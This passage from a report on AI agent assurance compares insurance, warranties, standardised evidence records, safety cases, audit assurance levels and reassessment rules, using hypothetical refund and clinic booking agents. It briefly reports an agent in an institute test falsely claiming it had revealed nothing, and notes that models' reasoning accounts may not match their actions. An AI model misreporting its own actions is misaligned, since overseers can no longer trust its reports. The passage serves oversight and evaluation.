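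The experience suggests that insurers are more likely to improve agents by requiring a few specific controls than by making fine price distinctions. A cap on hourly refunds is a good candidate because the insurer can check it easily and it limits the loss whatever the model does. But insurance can also make clients less careful. Zhu warns that they may change how they deploy, monitor or escalate once they have cover. The retailer might stop checking refunds overnight if it expected the insurer to pay for fraud, although a large deductible would give it a reason to keep checking.

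### How supporters answer the objections

In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares a certified agent to a car whose airbags and anti-lock brakes can lower its owner's premium. He also cites crash tests and UL's product tests as earlier cases in which insurers supported independent testing.

The car comparison works well for controls that limit losses, such as a cap on refunds, but less well for the agent as a whole. Cars of the same model leave the factory with much the same brakes, so insurers can use claims on thousands of them to check whether a crash test predicts injuries. But two retailers with the same refund agent may have given it different tools and limits.

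Zhu responds to the objection that insurers lack data by arguing that they can't wait for it. By the time they have a full claims history, clients will have fixed expectations about cover, and the riskiest clients may have been the most eager to buy it. Zhu recommends that insurers start with clear policy boundaries, good monitoring and limits on shared dependencies. This is sensible advice for running an insurance business under uncertainty, but it means that early premiums will involve a lot of judgement.

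*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes forward-looking tests, much like the penetration tests that cyber insurers use. An insurer could test an agent after each major change instead of waiting years for claims, which would help with agents that change often. But this brings back the problem that premiums were supposed to solve, that results from different tests are hard to compare. If one insurer runs 100 prompts and another runs 5,000 different ones, their prices will differ partly because their tests differ.

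For losses too large for private insurers, the same report suggests mutual insurance owned by the model developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Kvist cites as a precedent the US Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance for nuclear plants with government cover for losses above it, according to TBPN Digest. Such arrangements could help victims get compensation, but a buyer couldn't use a government guarantee to judge which of two refund agents was safer.

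A performance warranty ties the price more directly to a test. The insurer pays if a system's performance falls below an agreed level. Zhu describes one from the insurer Mosaic and Munich Re's aiSure business, designed for systems with measurable accuracy, such as fraud detection. For the refund agent, the insurer might pay if staff rechecked a random sample of a year's refunds and found that more than 2% were wrong. Two retailers with the same threshold, payout and definition of a wrong refund could then compare their premiums much more easily.

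However, the measure may not match the loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. If fraudsters obtained 1,200 false refunds in one night and the agent made no other mistakes among 100,000 refunds that year, its error rate would be 1.2%. The retailer would have lost £60,000, but the warranty would pay nothing.

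## Could third parties compare evidence records instead of test scores?

An insurance premium and a test score both reduce a deployment to one number, which does not show which configuration the assessors examined or how. An alternative is to let each deployer keep its own tests and to standardise the report. This report, or evidence record, sets out in a set format what the testers examined, how they examined it, what they found and when the result expires. Similarly, investors can compare the debts of a bakery and a shipping line because company accounts report them under the same headings.

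### AIUC's proposal to the Financial Stability Board

The most concrete version for agents is in AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board. It asks banks to link each risk to the decision they eventually make about the deployment. For the refund agent, the links might be:

1. **Risk**: the agent pays the same refund twice.
2. **Control objective**: each order gets at most one refund.
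3. **Control**: the payment tool looks for an earlier payment.
4. **Test method**: simulate 50 timeouts that occur just after a payment.
5. **Acceptance criterion**: no second payment.
6. **Finding and repair**: what went wrong, what the retailer changed and how the retest went.
7. **Residual risk**: what could still go wrong.
8. **Decision**: approve the agent, restrict it or stop using it.

The record would also describe the configuration and operating envelope, name the person responsible, and list the events that require a new assessment. It would give the deployment one of six statuses: approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment.

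AIUC wants banks to rely on logs of what an agent did, including its tool calls, the permissions it used and any human approvals. It advises them to treat the model's account of its reasoning as unverified, because it may not match the steps the model took. In the test by the Singapore and South Korean institutes, for example, one agent falsely reported that it had revealed nothing.

However, AIUC doesn't ask the Board to prescribe standard evidence, and it treats machine-readable formats as optional. That is reasonable in advice for banks of every size, but it makes their records much less comparable. Under "findings", one bank could count failures by type while another gave only a general reassurance. The Board revised its documentation advice for the final version, according to DIGIT, but banks don't have to follow it and can still keep records in different forms.

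### Two records side by side

Suppose a pharmacy chain with both shops and clinics is considering the refund agent and the booking agent. Each vendor supplies a record from an existing customer. Both records are invented for this example.

| | Retailer's refund agent | Clinic's booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model M, version 1; £50 limit in the payment tool's code | Model M, version 1; privacy rules in the instructions |
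| Operating envelope | Refunds up to £50 on orders under 30 days old, for verified account holders | Routine appointments for registered adults who pass the identity check |
| Test method | 300 requests for more than £50; 50 timeouts after payment | 300 attempts to obtain another patient's details |
| Acceptance criteria | No payment above £50; no second payment | No disclosure |
| Findings | No payment above £50; 10 second payments | One disclosure, to a caller posing as a patient's daughter |
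| Repair and retest | Tool now looks for an earlier payment; none paid twice in 50 new timeouts | New wording in the instructions; no disclosure in 30 new attempts |
| Residual risk | Fraud of up to £60,000 before staff notice | A persistent caller might still obtain a record |
| Tester | Outside firm | Clinic's internal audit team |
| Status | Approved | Conditionally approved; staff review ten calls a week |
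| Reassess after | New model, tool or limit | New model or data source, or any disclosure |

The buyer can compare the evidence for each repair even though the tests have almost nothing in common. The refund agent originally paid twice in 20% of timeouts. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 50 successes in a row would have been about 1 in 70,000 (0.8⁵⁰). The booking agent originally failed once in 300 attempts. If the new wording had made no difference, there would still have been a 90% chance of seeing no disclosure in 30 new attempts. The clinic would need about 900 independent attempts without a disclosure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1 in 300.

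The buyer can also judge which results are likely to apply to its own deployments. The refund limit should work in the chain's shops if the chain keeps the same payment tool. The disclosure result is less useful, because the chain would connect the booking agent to different records and perhaps a different identity check.

The records also show some gaps. The retailer's record includes no test for wrongly refused refunds, and the clinic's has none for callers with urgent symptoms. A hurried buyer could overlook both. A standard form could prevent this by listing the main risks for each kind of work and requiring "not tested" beside any risk without a test.

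The buyer can't conclude from the records that either agent is safer. One agent made no overpayments in 300 requests and the other made one disclosure in 300 attempts, but these are different failures, and the two testers may not have tried equally hard to cause them. The records also lack an operational profile (the number of real requests of each kind), so the buyer can't calculate how often either problem would arise. If the vendors added one, the buyer could begin to estimate losses.

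### The safety case

A record lists evidence without necessarily explaining why that evidence is enough. A safety case adds the explanation. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument connects the facts to the claim. The authors are mostly researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For the refund agent, part of a safety case might be:

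- **Claim**: a fraud can cost the retailer no more than £60,000 before staff stop it.
- **Evidence**: the payment tool allows 100 refunds an hour of up to £50 each, and staff noticed each of last year's frauds within 12 hours.
- **Argument**: these figures limit the loss to £60,000, if staff are as quick next time.

A reviewer can accept both pieces of evidence and still reject the argument. For example, all of last year's frauds may have begun on working days. One that began on a holiday weekend could cost £360,000 if staff took 72 hours to notice it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that reviewers look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions of this kind.

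Safety cases are hard to compare when their writers don't share terminology. Lee and colleagues note that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. They propose a shared classification of claims, arguments and evidence, together with reusable templates for whole safety cases and smaller patterns for common problems. One pattern applies when nobody knows for certain what a system's correct answers are. The developer compares the system with whatever it replaces and argues that it adds no unacceptable risk.

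This pattern would suit many custom agents, but it can hide large differences between them. Two retailers might both claim that their agent wrongly refuses refunds no more often than their staff did. If one retailer's staff wrongly refused 1% of refunds and the other's 8%, both claims could be true even though one agent has eight times the error rate of the other. A template would make comparison easier only if it also required the baseline figure.

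A safety case can look complete and still miss a serious danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A retailer that has used an agent for a year without trouble could easily make the same assumption about the agent.

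### Assurance levels

Readers also need to know how closely an assessor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced models. The lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and two of the many co-authors work at AIUC.

| Level | Typical length | How the auditor works | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
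|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system from outside and relies heavily on the company's statements | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, reads internal records and interviews staff | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Can examine any system or decision and monitors changes continuously | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
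| 4, very high | Continuous | Looks for deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The levels describe confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the safety of the system. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily take a higher level to mean a safer product, as they did with Common Criteria.

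Most of the detail at the upper levels concerns training data, computing hardware and model weights, which a retailer usually doesn't control. A version for custom agents could be simpler. For a payment limit, the assessor could record whether they relied on the deployer's description, tried the limit on a test account, or checked the tool that handles real payments. An insurer could then give more weight to results checked on the live system.

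The levels don't specify how much assurance a deployment needs. Under the principle of validated deployment, the standard of evidence rises with an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. Developers build suitable test environments, deployers set the criteria for release, updates and withdrawal, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic conditions. The clinic's booking agent would therefore need stronger evidence than a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The principle doesn't define how much stronger, so two clinics could both follow it and set different requirements.

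### What agent developers disclose now

Most developers currently publish too little to fill in even a short record. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 widely used agents and agent-building platforms, up to the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
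|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Published results on ability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

Claude Code was the only product with information of all eight kinds. The products from Manus and Moonshot AI each had one kind. The University of Cambridge, which led the project, said in its news release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that basic safety disclosure is "dangerously lagging".

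Business platforms for building custom agents had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%. A buyer can compare two products on a point only if both developers have disclosed it. If the gaps fell at random, two of these platforms would have only about one of the eight kinds of information in common. The true overlap may be larger, because these companies tend to publish the same things, such as security certifications.

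A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and developers' replies, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Developers may also show serious buyers more in confidence. But the index covers the products that companies sell, not the agents made from them by retailers and clinics, which have even less reason to publish their tests.

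Business users configure agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform by filling in templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, so neither can complete an evidence record alone. The platform also went through outside penetration testing, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. AIUC suggests that providers publish consistent information and notify customers of changes, while each deployer documents what it couldn't find out.

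### Changes that void a result

AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the deployment's risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion. Many of the examples it lists involve no edit to the agent.

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces version 1 | Everything that depends on the model's behaviour |
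| Instructions or guardrails | The retailer adds "be generous to loyal customers" | Tests with persuasive customers |
| Data | Order records now include gift messages | Tests for disclosure and hidden instructions |
| Tools or permissions | The refund limit rises to £200 | Payment tests and the largest possible loss |
| Memory | The agent starts to keep every conversation | Tests for leaks between customers |
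| Human oversight | Finance closes its night shift | The time staff need to notice fraud |
| Use | The retailer opens in France | Tests of language and legal rights |
| Threats | Fraudsters discover a new trick | Tests with known attacks |

A silent model update is especially awkward because the deployer may not know that the configuration it tested has changed. Lee and colleagues warn that outside providers can change their models without notice. A cryptographic fingerprint of the retailer's files would not reveal the change, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Some providers let customers choose a fixed version, but they eventually withdraw old versions.

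The retailer can watch for updates by repeating the same tests every day. Suppose the agent normally passes 95% of 100 difficult tasks, and the retailer investigates whenever it fails more than ten. If an update lowers the pass rate to 85%, the retailer has about a 90% chance of noticing on the first day. On a normal day, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. These figures assume the tasks are independent. The daily test would not detect a new fault that affects one refund in 1,000, so the retailer can use it to decide when to investigate but still needs a full assessment.

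### Fixed intervals, material changes and approval in advance

The simplest rule for expiry is a fixed interval, such as the three months between AIUC-1's outside tests. It requires no judgement and can catch changes that nobody noticed. But a risky change made the day after a test can go unexamined until the next one, and unchanged agents get the same retest as changed ones.

Under a second rule, the deployer reassesses the agent after a material change. The EU AI Act uses a version of this rule for high-risk systems, such as agents that score job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

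The European definition is narrower than AIUC's, which covers any change that could reasonably affect the risk. Under the European definition, a company may need to test a system to find out whether a change has affected its compliance. A recruiter that adds one sentence to a hiring agent's instructions might consider the edit minor and never run the test that would have shown otherwise. AIUC's definition avoids this problem, but under a strict reading it would cover almost every edit to an agent's instructions.

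Small changes can also add up. If a retailer reassesses only when an edit lowers the pass rate by 10 percentage points, six edits that each lower it by two points would lower it by 12 points without a reassessment. The retailer can avoid this by comparing each version with the last fully assessed version instead of the version before it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The EU AI Act has a similar exception. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified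 in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

A plan for the refund agent might let the retailer reword its messages or lower the refund limit after an automated test, but require a full assessment before the retailer raised the limit or added a tool. New model versions would be harder to include. A new version could pass all the old tests and still fail in a way nobody had thought to test, so the plan would also have to require new scenarios.

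Suppose the retailer makes 52 small edits a year, changes the model three times and adds one tool. A full assessment costs £10,000 and an automated test £100.

| Rule | Tests in a year | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval of three months | 4 full | £40,000 | Changes can go untested for up to three months |
| After a material change | 4 full | £40,000 | The small edits go untested if the retailer considers them immaterial |
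| Small edits approved in advance | 52 automated, 4 full | £45,200 | Automated tests find only the faults their authors expected |

The retailer would probably do best to follow a plan for small edits, commission a full assessment after larger changes, and add one assessment a year to catch anything it had missed. This would cost £55,200 in total. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for the largest AI companies, with periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. They also want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

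In a reassessment, AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts if the deployer can show that the rest is unaffected. A record makes this easier because it links each result to a control.

### Unread, selective and confidential records

Complete records could be too long for anyone to read. AIUC's illustrative package has 11 groups of evidence, so an auditor with forty agents would have 440 to examine. AIUC replies that boards, supervisors and technical staff can each receive a version of the same evidence with the right amount of detail. Lee and colleagues envisage a registry in which oversight bodies can compare systems, and software that checks safety cases for completeness. Software could quickly find every agent whose payment limit exists only in its instructions, but only if the form had a separate field for this, which is another reason to standardise more than AIUC proposes.

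Selective reporting is a more serious objection, because an accurate record of a passed test can mislead readers if it leaves out earlier failed tests. Suppose a retailer's refund agent fails 1% of the time, and the pass rule is no failures in 100 runs. The agent has a 37% chance of passing one test, but if the retailer repeats the test up to five times, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

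Selective reporting was also a problem in medical research, so leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. A deployer could likewise register each test and its acceptance criterion with an outside body before running it, and later account for every registered test. An assessor could also check the deployer's logs for unreported tests. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at the second assurance level can detect a company that reports only its favourable results, while those at the first level accept most of the company's statements without checking them.

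Companies may also refuse to share records that contain trade secrets or would help attackers. Fraudsters who learned of the £50 limit, for example, could claim £49. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. In its public record, the retailer could state that the payment tool enforces a limit in code but leave out the amount. An insurer would still need the amount to estimate losses and could see it in confidence.

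Confidentiality also makes results harder to check. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an assessor repeating a test may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the marking rules, and developers can't always share these securely. An outsider can therefore use a redacted record to work out what to ask about, but may have to trust another assessor's answer.

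Finally, the records have no common scale for severity. AIUC wants each finding to include its severity but doesn't define the levels. It does propose common categories for the consequences of incidents, including financial loss, data exposure and service disruption. Deployers could add amounts in ordinary units, such as pounds lost, patients affected and hours needed to put things right. The pharmacy chain could then see that one agent might lose £60,000 in a night and the other might reveal a patient's diagnosis to a relative, but it would still have to decide which was worse.
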